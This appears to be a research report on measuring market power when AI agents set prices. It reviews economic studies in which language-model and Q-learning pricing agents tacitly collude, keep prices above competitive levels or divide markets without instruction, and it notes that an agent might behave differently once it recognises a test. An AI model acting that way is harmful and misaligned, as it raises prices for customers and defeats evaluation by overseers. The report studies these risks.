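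An alternative method starts from the firm's purchases. Robert Hall developed it in 1988 for whole industries, and Jan De Loecker and Frederic Warzynski adapted it to individual firms in 2012. It requires an input that the firm can adjust freely within the year, such as materials. It also requires the output elasticity of that input, θ, which is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1% more of it.

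Suppose a company has $100 million of sales, spends $70 million on variable inputs, and has a θ of 0.85. Using 1% more inputs would cost $0.7 million and produce 0.85% more output, which would sell for $0.85 million at the current price. The markup is the ratio of the two, 0.85/0.70, or 1.21. In general,

markup = θ / (spending on the variable input as a share of revenue)

The derivation assumes that the firm minimises its costs and that its purchases do not change the price of the input. A large employer that can hold wages down violates the second assumption. But the formula does not require a theory of how firms compete or a definition of the market's boundaries.

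De Loecker and colleagues applied this method to publicly traded American companies, using data from 1955 to 2016. They used the cost of goods sold as the variable input. This accounting item covers materials, energy, production wages and other expenses directly tied to what a company sells. The sales-weighted average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. A firm with a markup of 1.21 has a Lerner index of 0.17, and a firm with a markup of 1.61 has one of 0.38.

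Most firms did not share in this increase. The median markup did not change, while the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. Sales also moved towards firms that already had high markups.

High markups might only pay for higher overheads, so De Loecker and colleagues also examined profits. Overheads rose from 15% to 21% of total costs, and the average profit rate, after overheads and capital costs, rose from about 1% to about 8% of sales. They concluded that firms were charging more than their overheads required. The result changed little when they fixed θ at 0.85 for every firm and year. At that value, the increase in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 means that variable costs fell from 70 cents to 53 cents per dollar of sales.

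### The dispute over the estimates

The estimate depends heavily on which costs count as variable. De Loecker and colleagues left out selling, general and administrative expenses, which include advertising, rent and the pay of sales staff and executives. The economist James Traina objected in 2018 that much of this spending also rises with sales. If firms spend less on making things and more on marketing them, cost of goods sold shrinks as a share of revenue, and the estimated markup rises even if the full cost of selling one more unit is unchanged.

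Steve Bond and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (2021). The formula uses the effect of an input on output, but company accounts record revenue. A firm with market power has to lower its price to sell more, so its revenue grows by a smaller percentage than its output. A profit-maximising firm buys more of an input until the last 1% costs as much as it adds to revenue. At that point the elasticity of revenue equals the input's share of revenue. Dividing one by the other gives a markup of 1, whatever the true markup is. If an estimate made this way differs from 1, the difference comes from some other feature of the data or method.

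Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found a simpler problem when they reran the study for a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. The original code dropped 27% of the observations, mostly because the companies had not reported selling, general and administrative expenses as a separate item. The original article did not mention this restriction, and its main calculation does not use those expenses. American accounting rules do not require companies to list them separately, and Ford, Delta Air Lines and UPS have not done so consistently.

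With those observations restored, the average markup still ended at about the same level in 2016, but finance and insurance accounted for almost all of the increase. The data count a bank's interest income as sales but usually leave its interest payments out of the cost of goods sold. As a result, the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rose from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35, so the Lerner index increased by about 0.03 instead of 0.21. Markups within existing firms fell on average. Sales still moved towards high-markup firms, and the highest markups still rose, though by about half as much as in the original.

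De Loecker and colleagues replied that unusual drug companies had driven these results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the drug industry and got nearly the same averages as before. This is a strong answer to their objection, but it does not settle whether American market power has grown. De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, still report increases since 1980 in markups, profit rates and stock-market values. The antitrust scholars Baker and Scott Morton also argue that market power has grown, citing studies whose methods have different weaknesses. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviewed long-run studies of particular industries and found evidence in them for the importance of technology, but not for weak antitrust enforcement.

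These estimates depend heavily on how the data are put together, which is a concern for anyone hoping to use them to detect the economic power of AI agents. The choice of which companies to include can by itself change the estimated rise in the Lerner index over three decades by a factor of about seven.

### What an AI agent does to the accounts

Suppose the imaginary seller has annual sales of $100 million, $70 million of costs in cost of goods sold, and a θ of 0.85. Its estimated markup is 1.21. It replaces $20 million worth of buyers, planners and clerks with an AI agent that also costs $20 million a year. Prices, sales and total costs stay the same. The estimate depends on how the seller pays for the agent and where its accountant records the cost:

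| How the seller does the work | Cost of goods sold | Estimated markup | Lerner index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $70 million | 0.85/0.70 = 1.21 | 0.18 |
| Rented model, recorded in cost of goods sold | $70 million | 0.85/0.70 = 1.21 | 0.18 |
| Rented model, recorded as overhead | $50 million | 0.85/0.50 = 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Its own computers, recorded as capital | $50 million | 0.85/0.50 = 1.70 | 0.41 |

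The increase from 1.21 to 1.70 is larger than the increase De Loecker and colleagues reported for the whole economy over 36 years, even though no customer pays more.

The higher figure is an error if the seller must buy more computers whenever it sells more baskets, because its true marginal cost has not fallen. If the same computers could handle twice the sales, one more basket costs less than before and the true markup has risen. Even then, the seller needs the larger margin on each basket to cover a fixed cost that has replaced a running one, and it has gained no new ability to raise its price.

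A better estimate of θ could correct the error in the first case. The remaining inputs now contribute less to output, and a θ of 0.61 would bring the markup back to 1.21. But De Loecker and colleagues estimated θ for broad sectors, using five years of data at a time. Their method would assign the sector's old θ to an early adopter among conventional shops for years, and the adopter would appear to have market power because it adopted before the others.

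### Markups at firms that use AI

The same difficulty affects the most direct American evidence. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimated how far firms had adopted AI from the share of their job advertisements that list AI skills. They compared changes in that share with changes in concentration and markups across fewer than 90 industries, separately for 2010–2018 and 2019–2025.

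In the first period, if one industry's AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its HHI rose by about 30% more. In the second period, the difference was close to zero. Markups rose by about 5% more in the first period, though this estimate is only weakly significant, and by about 4% more in the second. After 2019, measured markups were still rising faster where firms hired more people with AI skills, but someone looking only at the HHI would have concluded that AI had stopped mattering for competition.

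Firooz and colleagues measured a change in markup as the change in sales relative to cost of goods sold. In the table, that ratio rises when the seller moves its labour costs elsewhere in the accounts. If AI adopters tend to do this, some of the 4% may reflect the change in accounting. Firooz and colleagues also say that their results are correlations and may not show the effect of AI.

Their theoretical model offers an explanation that does not depend on accounting. Firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, so the largest adopt first. Large firms also face less elastic demand. In the model, a firm of standard size faces an elasticity of 7.2 and has a Lerner index of 0.14, while one producing ten times as much faces an elasticity of about 4.1 and has an index of 0.24. When AI becomes cheaper, adopters' costs fall but they pass on only part of the saving to customers, and the average markup keeps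 rising as AI spreads. If AI instead spreads because it becomes easier to adopt, the average markup rises at first but falls once smaller firms with lower markups adopt it and win customers.

In both cases, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms have adopted AI. Past that point, cheaper AI lowers the HHI but raises the average Lerner index. Firooz and colleagues put current American adoption at about 18% and expect concentration to fall from here. This forecast is fragile because their calibrated model produces an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak, and they cite other surveys in which 70% or more of firms use AI.

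High markups are also not necessarily harmful in the model. A subsidy of about 3% of adopters' revenue would raise the average markup but leave people better off, by the equivalent of 0.35% of consumption, because productive firms would expand. The model cannot show how powerful an AI developer might become, because it assumes many equal developers and free entry. Each developer charges 50% above marginal cost, a Lerner index of 0.33, and this margin only just covers the cost of entering the market.

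The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) separates firms that use AI from firms that develop it. It finds no significant link between adopting non-generative AI, such as forecasting software, and increases in market power. Its evidence on generative AI is only descriptive, but suggests opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already have stronger capabilities. Markups grow faster at firms that patent AI-related inventions, particularly in information and communication technology, where AI is often the product itself.

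On this evidence, firms that develop AI are more likely to gain power over prices than firms that use it. Firooz and colleagues' results may fit this pattern, since job advertisements for AI skills probably identify many firms that build AI systems as well as firms that only use them. But patents are themselves legal monopolies on inventions, and firms that patent heavily may have had rising markups for other reasons.

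### What it costs to answer one more query

An AI developer pays both to train a model and to run it. Training costs about the same whether the model later serves a thousand people or a billion. Running the model to answer requests, called inference, uses electricity and time on expensive chips, so its cost grows with use.

A developer that spends $1 billion training a model, pays $2 in inference costs per million tokens, and charges $3 has a Lerner index of 0.33. It must sell a quadrillion tokens to recover the training cost from its $1 margin per million. If competition drove the index to zero, the developer would never recover any of that cost. A positive index is therefore compatible with heavy losses, and some margin above marginal cost is necessary for anyone to train models commercially.

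Marginal cost can also change from hour to hour. At night, when many chips would otherwise be idle, a million extra tokens may cost the developer only $0.20 in electricity. If the developer charges $3 for them, its index is 0.93. At noon it may have to rent more chips for $2, which lowers the index to 0.33. An annual average would not show this variation, and an investigator who counted only electricity as marginal cost would overstate the developer's power for much of the day.

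Training is also hard to classify because models stay on the OECD's frontier for only a few months, so a developer may have to keep training new ones to keep its customers. Those costs recur, but they don't rise with each query, so they aren't part of marginal cost. A developer could therefore have a high Lerner index while struggling to survive.

Falling prices for AI models are also weak evidence that margins are low. If the price of a given quality of output fell from $10 to $2 while its marginal cost fell from $8 to $0.50, customers would pay 80% less, but the Lerner index would rise from 0.20 to 0.75. The OECD adds that AI agents use far more tokens per task than earlier systems, so the cost of a task can rise even as the price per token falls.

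### Selling below cost

A company that wants to grow quickly may charge less than its marginal cost. Suppose the imaginary seller's agent cuts the price of a basket to $54 while the marginal cost stays at $60. The Lerner index falls to −0.11. Over a year, the seller loses $24 million on four million baskets, and most of its rivals close. The seller then raises the price back to $100 and sells six million baskets a year. This earns it $240 million a year above marginal cost, enough to recover the loss in just over five weeks.

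The index was lowest in the year the seller gained most of its power. Someone watching it for a warning would have seen nothing alarming until the price went up, after the rivals had gone. The plan fails if rivals can easily return, so a negative index might indicate a coming monopoly, a clearance sale or a bad business. To tell these apart, an investigator would have to combine the index with the seller's market share and evidence of how easily rivals can enter the market.

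The Lerner index is also hard to apply to AI services because many have no price per unit. It is undefined for a free assistant, since the formula would divide by a price of zero. With a subscription of $20 a month, the index is 0.75 for a customer whose questions cost $5 a month to answer and −2 for one whose questions cost $60. The developer might charge a flat fee to attract heavy users, to avoid complicated bills, or because most subscribers ask few questions, so a loss on heavy users does not by itself show that it is trying to drive out competitors.

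### Why a gross margin is not a Lerner index

Companies don't publish Lerner indices, but many publish a similar-looking measure, gross margin, which is sales minus cost of goods sold, divided by sales. In its financial year to January 2025, the chip designer Nvidia reported revenue of $130.5 billion and a cost of revenue of $32.6 billion, a gross margin of 75%. The OECD's brief on AI markets puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, at 90% in 2023.

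A gross margin uses the average cost of everything sold, while the Lerner index uses the cost of one more unit. De Loecker and colleagues explain that the two coincide only if average and marginal cost are equal, which rules out fixed costs and economies of scale. If cost of goods sold is the variable input, the markup formula gives

Lerner index = 1 − (1 − gross margin) / θ

A gross margin of 75% implies an index of 0.71 if θ is 0.85, and 0.58 if θ is 0.60. Neither θ is an estimate for Nvidia, whose true θ might differ from both. If the factories that make its chips were full, the cost of one more chip could also be far above the average cost. The cost of revenue also excludes the $12.9 billion that Nvidia spent on research and development that year, although its products depend on that spending.

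Even so, a 75% margin is too high to dismiss as an accounting quirk. Research and development took about 10% of revenue, which left a large surplus. Together with the market share, the surplus is fairly good evidence of market power in chips, though it does not show how much of it came from a temporary shortage.

The evidence on the developers of AI models is much weaker. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur describe mounting losses and heavy cash burn at the leading laboratories, and a first profitable quarter at Anthropic. These figures combine the costs of training, research and inference, so they are little help in estimating the margin on one more query. A developer with $10 billion of revenue, $4 billion of inference costs and $8 billion of training costs would lose $2 billion, but would still have a 60% gross margin if it recorded only inference in cost of goods sold. If it stopped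 training, it would make a $6 billion profit, at least until customers left for a better model.

### Cheap models and costly exits

Narayanan and Kapur argue that competition will eventually push the price of inference towards its marginal cost. They rely on the Bertrand paradox. If two developers sell the same product for $3 and each unit costs them $2 to supply, either can take all the customers by charging $2.99. The other then charges $2.98, and the price falls until it reaches $2. The Lerner index is then zero, even though the HHI is 5,000. In Cournot's model, by contrast, two equal firms facing a demand elasticity of 2 would each have a Lerner index of 0.25.

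In their view, the leading models are nearly interchangeable, the laboratories have similar cost structures, and customers can switch cheaply. They also examine six older industries that needed a lot of capital. Builders of railways, electricity networks, telecommunications and airlines rarely kept much of the value they created. American railways earned an estimated 15% a year on capital up to 1860, before the network matured, but later competition bankrupted many of them. High margins at AI companies today would therefore be weak evidence of lasting power.

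Two of the six industries partly escaped. Cloud-computing companies made it costly for customers to leave, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC became almost the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI laboratories to follow the cloud companies by selling complete business systems and embedding themselves in their customers' operations. They point out that business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

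The first half of this argument depends on conditions that may not hold. Bertrand's price war happens only if sellers offer the same product and have enough capacity to serve one another's customers. Narayanan and Kapur themselves mention a recent period of token scarcity, and a developer whose chips are fully used gains little from undercutting its rivals. Models also differ at particular jobs, such as programming, so some customers will pay more for the one they prefer. If prices did fall to marginal cost, developers could not pay for training out of inference revenue, and some would leave the market. The survivors might then have less reason to cut prices. Prices near cost are most plausible for older or simpler tasks that many models do equally well.

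The second half, about lock-in, is easier to accept because it relies on methods that have already worked for software companies. It also causes more trouble for anyone using the Lerner index. Suppose the imaginary seller pays a developer $500,000 a year for its agent, exactly what the service costs to provide. Switching developers would cost a one-time $200,000 to transfer records and test a replacement. If the seller expects to need an agent for four more years, the developer could charge up to $50,000 more per year before switching became worthwhile.

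At $550,000 the developer's index would be 0.09. At the current price it is zero, although the developer could already charge more. If the agent keeps adding suppliers and customer records to a system that only this developer supports, the cost of moving might reach $2 million in two years. The developer could then charge an extra $500,000 a year over the same four-year horizon, so its potential index would be 0.50. Its actual index would stay at zero until it raised its price. To track the growth of this power, someone would have to ask the seller how much it would cost to move to another system.

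## Applying the measures when AI agents run the firms

Researchers who simulate a market know each firm's marginal cost and the price that competition would produce, because they choose the formulas for cost and demand. In studies of real firms, investigators rarely know marginal cost and never observe the price that competition would have produced. In a simulation, researchers can put AI agents in charge of every firm, wait for prices to settle, and check which measures reflect the change in prices.

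### Profit gain

A firm that raises its price may earn no more than before, because customers leave. Researchers therefore usually track profits in these markets as well as prices, and compare them with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is what a firm earns when every firm sets the price that suits it best in a single round, given the others' prices. The monopoly benchmark is what it earns when one owner sets all the prices to maximise total profit. The profit gain is the part of the distance between the two that the firms have covered:

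profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose each of the ten sellers of household goods would earn $4 million a year under competition, and $12 million if a single owner set all their prices. If each now earns $10 million, that is $6 million more than under competition, out of a possible $8 million, so the profit gain is 6/8, or 0.75.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, applied this measure to a simulated market with two sellers. Their products differ slightly, so the competitive price is about 47% above marginal cost, and the Lerner index is 0.32 when the profit gain is zero. The profit gain measures only the market power that the sellers add by competing less, not what they have at the competitive price.

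Each seller was a Q-learning program, an older kind of software that learns by trial and error. It kept a table of 3,375 numbers, one for every combination of the two sellers' last prices and the 15 prices it could charge next. Each number was an estimate of the long-run profit from that choice. After every round, the program adjusted the number for the choice it had just made. It picked prices at random at first and gradually shifted to those with the highest estimates. Nobody told it to cooperate, and it could not communicate with its rival.

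Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of settings for how fast the programs learned and how quickly they stopped experimenting. The average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and it was lower but still substantial with three or four sellers. Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning that sellers hold prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating.

Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that learning programs may also end up with high prices by mistake, because they experiment too little. Calvano and colleagues have two good reasons to think that this does not explain their programs' high prices. When one program cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, after which both gradually returned to the old price. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a cut, the profit gain was small.

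With typical settings, a pair of programs needed about 850,000 rounds before their strategies stopped changing. At one price change a minute, that would take more than a year and a half. Prices started to rise much earlier, but the long and costly training was a reason to doubt that such programs would collude in real markets.

### Sellers run by language models

Language models don't need this training, because their developers have already done it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents running GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, set prices for both sellers in the same kind of market. In every round, each agent received its marginal cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, but was not given the demand formula or told that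 its rival was also software.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. In one, they reminded the agent not to undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that a seller who undercuts its competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The owner of the imaginary seller could write either sentence without thinking about collusion, and her choice might change the seller's Lerner index more than any of her decisions about the warehouse.

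The agents' notes suggest that concern about price wars partly explains the high prices. Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. It then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the notes, which may not reflect what produced a decision. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so the high prices probably have other causes too. The main results held when Fish and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

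*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports price increases of 22% with two patient language-model agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The rise from two to three is surprising because a larger group should find it harder to cooperate. One possible reason is that a third seller lowers the competitive price, which leaves more room to raise prices above it. If the decline after three agents continued, ten sellers would gain almost nothing from colluding.

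### Price collusion with an unchanged HHI

The number of sellers may matter less than which model runs them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, set up a market with four sellers and used the cheapest current models from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee tried 11 combinations of models and ran each 20 times for 200 rounds. The marginal cost is 1 throughout. In the table, the Lerner index comes from the average price over the last 50 rounds:

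| Who ran the four sellers | Average price | Lerner index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One of each model | 1.41 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | 0.62 | −0.15 |

Four equal sellers have an HHI of 2,500, whether they charge the competitive price or the monopoly price. In runs where prices settled, the four sellers' prices were typically identical to the cent, so their shares were equal too. An authority that watched only the HHI would not have noticed that the Lerner index nearly doubled in the Claude markets.

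In the GPT markets, profits alone would wrongly suggest fierce competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price. At those prices, so many customers stopped buying that the sellers earned less than they would have under competition, which made the profit gain negative.

The Lerner index can mislead in the opposite way. In four of the Gemini runs, the price got stuck at 3.00, which gives an index of 0.67, but each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit. The high index in these runs shows that customers were harmed, but not that the sellers had market power. A high Lerner index is much better evidence of market power when the profit gain is also high.

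Neither measure shows which seller is responsible for high prices. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The Gemini sellers had kept the price high, and their Lerner index was slightly higher (0.46 against 0.44). But the DeepSeek sellers' lower price attracted more customers, and their profit gain was higher (0.87 against 0.59). An investigator looking for the firm that led prices up would therefore find one that benefited less. At those average prices, each DeepSeek seller would have about 28% of sales and each Gemini seller 22%, which makes the HHI only about 36 points higher than if all four had equal shares.

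Real markets will probably contain a mix of models. Lee's mixed markets had an average profit gain of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the single-model markets, but the difference could be due to chance. The combination of two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, more than either model reached alone. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. After about 30 rounds, both mostly stopped reacting to rivals, so the price stayed at the level it had reached.

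Only the fully mixed market, with one seller for each model, was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. But Lee compared seven mixed markets with their single-model counterparts, and each added comparison makes it likelier that at least one will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the result was no longer significant in Lee's main test and only just significant in a second one.

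*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gives some evidence that very different agents fail to cooperate. When language-model agents faced Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds. Together, these results suggest that a market with different kinds of agents is sometimes, but not reliably, safer for customers.

### When agents choose quantities

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) put GPT-4 in charge of firms that choose how much to produce, as in Cournot's model, and how much to invest in cutting costs. In nine runs with two firms, the average price ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level. The agents invested close to the best amount but produced far less than firms in a competitive market would.

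Deshpande and Jacobson also paired GPT-4 with a simple program that always chose the most profitable response to the previous round, and the price settled at the competitive level. They conclude that the agents restricted output deliberately when they faced one another. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could find the competitive outcome against a predictable rival, but a changing rival is harder to learn from, so some of the shortfall in output might still be error. An agent's power over prices depends on who else is in the market, so nobody can measure it by testing the agent alone.

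With five firms, whose competitive shares were 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four larger firms produced less than they would have under competition, while the smallest produced more and earned more than twice its competitive profit. When the two largest firms switched to the simple best-response program, the price fell almost to the competitive level, which suggests that they had been keeping it high.

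The HHI could fall while this was happening. It is 2,500 at the competitive shares. Suppose the four larger firms each cut output by 20% and the smallest doubles its own. Total output falls by 14%, so the price rises, but the HHI drops to about 2,280 because the small firm now has a larger share. These quantities are invented, but Deshpande and Jacobson found the same pattern.

Agents can also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied two firms that could each make two products. Three language models ran the firms, in same-model and mixed pairs, for 90 runs without any rules against collusion. On average, the HHI for each product was 49% above its competitive level. In half the runs, the division met the paper's definition of severe collusion, and mixed pairs did about as badly as same-model pairs.

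How much of this division the HHI captures depends on how the analyst defines the market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their experiment on an earlier one by Lin and co-authors (2024), in which each firm had a lower cost for one of the two products. The firms often sold about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. Under Cournot competition, the HHI for each product would be about 5,370, because each firm would already sell more of its cheaper product. After the division, it is about 8,890. But each firm sells 85 units in total, so an analyst who put both products in one market would get an HHI of 5,000 and miss the division.

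A higher HHI for each product does not prove that customers paid more. With the demand formula that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give, sales of 85 units imply a price of 57.5, compared with 63.3 under Cournot competition. In this example, the firms have divided the market but produce so much that customers pay less. *Institutional AI* defines "severe collusion" as a high degree of concentration and specialisation, without including prices. The HHI for each product is therefore good evidence of who sells what, but an investigator would need margins to tell whether the division had harmed anyone.

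### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, and the best-known study concerns petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly around that time. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers relied on adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station.

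In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it and did not change if only one did.

Assad and colleagues found no effect at monopoly stations. If the software had merely helped stations predict demand, a station without competitors should have earned more too, so the pattern fits weaker competition much better. It isn't proof of collusion, because the researchers inferred adoption from the prices themselves and could not see how the software set them. The software also predates today's language models.

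As in the simulations, the HHI would not show the change, because two equal stations have an HHI of 5,000 before and after they install the software. The Lerner index would rise only slightly. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 28% increase in its margin brings it to about 10 cents. This raises the index from about 0.06 to 0.07, which is very small compared with the changes in Lee's experiment. When margins are thin, even a large proportional increase can be hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary changes in costs.

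Some evidence comes from outside petrol markets. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Lee cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them have faster pricing technology. In the German study, by contrast, adoption by only one seller in a pair had no effect, so whether every seller must adopt before prices rise may depend on the market.

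### Seven sellers, one model

Competitors may buy their pricing software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov, who also worked on the petrol study, discuss the possibility that these firms collude in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). They describe the supplier as the hub of a wheel and the firms as its spokes.

Suppose one model runs seven of the ten sellers of household goods. A share that large is plausible. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who chose repeatedly among up to seven AI systems and returned to the ones that answered correctly. The most accurate system attracted 58% of the questions when it was available from the start, although its share of the systems' combined accuracy scores was only 29%. When it arrived halfway through, it attracted 36%, and the HHI rose from about 1,940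 to 2,430 even though users had gained an option.

The HHI for household goods stays at 1,000 because the sellers still have ten separate owners. If the seven agents acted as one firm, the market would in effect have one seller with 70% and three with 10% each, and the HHI would be 5,200. An index that economists developed for shareholders can describe the cases in between.

When one investment fund owns shares in two competitors, a price war between them costs the fund money on both sides. In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out what would happen if managers took such shareholders' interests into account. In their model, a firm maximises its own profit plus a fraction of each rival's profit. If λ is the fraction that firm *i* applies to the profit of firm *j*, then

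modified HHI = HHI + the sum of λ*ᵢⱼ* × *sᵢ* × *sⱼ* over all pairs of different firms

The index counts each pair of firms twice, once for the weight each firm gives the other's profit. Two equal firms that ignore each other's profits have an index of 5,000. If each gives the other's profit a weight of 0.4, the index rises by 2 × 0.4 × 50 × 50, or 2,000, to 7,000. With a weight of 1, it reaches 10,000, the same as a monopoly's. In Cournot's model, the average Lerner index then equals this modified HHI, instead of the ordinary one, divided by the elasticity of demand.

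One can use the same arithmetic for control instead of ownership. Let *k* be the weight that each of the seven agents puts on the profit of each of the other six sellers. There are 7 × 6, or 42, pairs, and each contributes 10 × 10 × *k*, so

index = 1,000 + 4,200*k*

If the agents ignore one another's profits, *k* is 0 and the index is 1,000. If they value all seven sellers' profits equally, *k* is 1 and the index is 5,200. The index reaches 1,800, the level at which American merger authorities call a market highly concentrated, when *k* is about 0.19. This version of the index is an illustration, and those authorities did not design their thresholds for it.

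It also takes the sellers' shares as fixed. With an elasticity of 1.2 and a cost of $60 a basket, an index of 5,200 implies a price of about $106, compared with $65 when all ten sellers compete. But if the seven cut their sales to raise the price, the other three would sell more. In Cournot's model, with identical products and costs, this would continue until the seven together had only 25% of the market. The index would then be 2,500 and the price about $76. Customers' loyalty to particular sellers would probably soften this effect, but the 5,200 figure is still best treated as a warning about the current shares rather than a forecast.

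### The dispute over common ownership

Economists disagree about whether shared owners make firms compete less, which affects how far any such index can be trusted. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that common ownership had raised US air fares by roughly 3% to 7%. Part of their evidence came from a merger of two large fund managers, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with air fares.

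Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data in a 2022 article and found no such effect. The modified HHI combines ownership with market shares, and they attributed the earlier correlation mainly to the market shares, which can change for the same reasons as fares, for example when an airline adds flights on a popular route. A study of breakfast cereal by Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson also found that prices were more consistent with firms maximising their own profits than with firms taking account of their shareholders' other investments.

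The weights are another weak point, because they depend on an assumption about who influences managers. Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of two rivals, and influence is proportional to shareholdings. If a different founder owns the other 90% of each firm, the weight is only about 0.01. If thousands of tiny investors own the rest, the weight is close to 1, as if the fund ran both firms. Few people would expect a 10% shareholder to have that much influence.

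Supporters of the theory respond that a fund doesn't need to instruct anyone to go easy on a rival. Miguel Antón and co-authors found that executives' pay depends less on their own firm's performance when rivals have the same owners, which would give them less reason to compete hard. This mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect on prices remains uncertain.

The critics' objection about market shares applies equally to AI agents. If prices rose along with 1,000 + 4,200*k*, the cause might be a change in the sellers' shares or in demand rather than the shared model. The other weakness is easier to fix with agents, because a tester can run an agent through the same decision a thousand times while varying something comparable to a firm's shareholders, which nobody can do with an airline's chief executive.

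### Estimating *k*

The simplest approach would be to estimate *k* from prices. If the elasticity is 1.2, each of the seven sellers should have a Lerner index of (0.1 + 0.6*k*) / 1.2. The actual index of 0.40 implies that *k* is about 0.63. But the sellers might have reached this price without any concern for each other's profits, because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them.

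Lee's experiment shows how misleading this method can be. The weight it infers for rivals' profits depends on how high prices are, and gives little evidence of why they are high. Sellers that gave each rival's profit a weight of about 0.8 would charge the average price of the Claude markets. The same calculation gives about 0.2 even for the market where every seller used a different model. For the GPT markets it gives about 4, as if each agent valued every rival's profit four times as much as its own seller's.

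A direct test would work better. A tester could copy the imaginary seller's agent and offer the copy a promotion that would earn its own seller $1,000 but cost the other six sellers run by the same model a total of $2,000. The copy should accept if its *k* is below 0.5 and refuse if it is higher. The tester could then vary the loss to estimate *k*. If the copy first refuses when the loss reaches $4,000, *k* is about 0.25.

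The promotion would have to be a one-off that rivals could not answer, because otherwise the agent might refuse it in expectation of a price war. The tester should also repeat the offer with a promotion that would cause losses for sellers running on other models. If the agent is just as unwilling to harm those sellers, it is reluctant to compete in general, which the shared model alone doesn't explain. An agent that recognises the test might also behave differently in a real market.

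### Why copies need not act as one

Copies of a model have the same trained parameters, but each has its own instructions, memory and owner. Seven agents told to make money for seven different sellers have no obvious reason to value one another's profits. In half of Lee's runs with four DeepSeek sellers, the agents undercut one another a cent at a time until the price was near the competitive level. Agents acting as a single firm would not have done this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found no sign that pairs running the same model colluded more than mixed pairs.

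Copies can still raise prices together without any concern for one another, because they tend to make the same choices. In Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases. Human sellers who want to avoid a price war without talking first have to guess what price the others will choose, but copies of one model may pick the same price from the start, even if *k* is zero.

The weight could also change suddenly, because the developer can update the model for all seven sellers at once. Their owners, by contrast, would find it hard to agree on a common pricing policy, and trying would usually be illegal. A developer that charges a flat fee gains little from higher kettle prices, but one that takes 5% of each seller's profit would gain from higher prices at all seven. If an update raised *k* from 0 to 0.5, the index would rise from 1,000 to 3,100, even though each seller's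 owner and 10% market share stayed the same. The developer would then have some control over the seven sellers' prices, though 95% of the extra profit would go to their owners.

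## Power held across many markets or over an essential input

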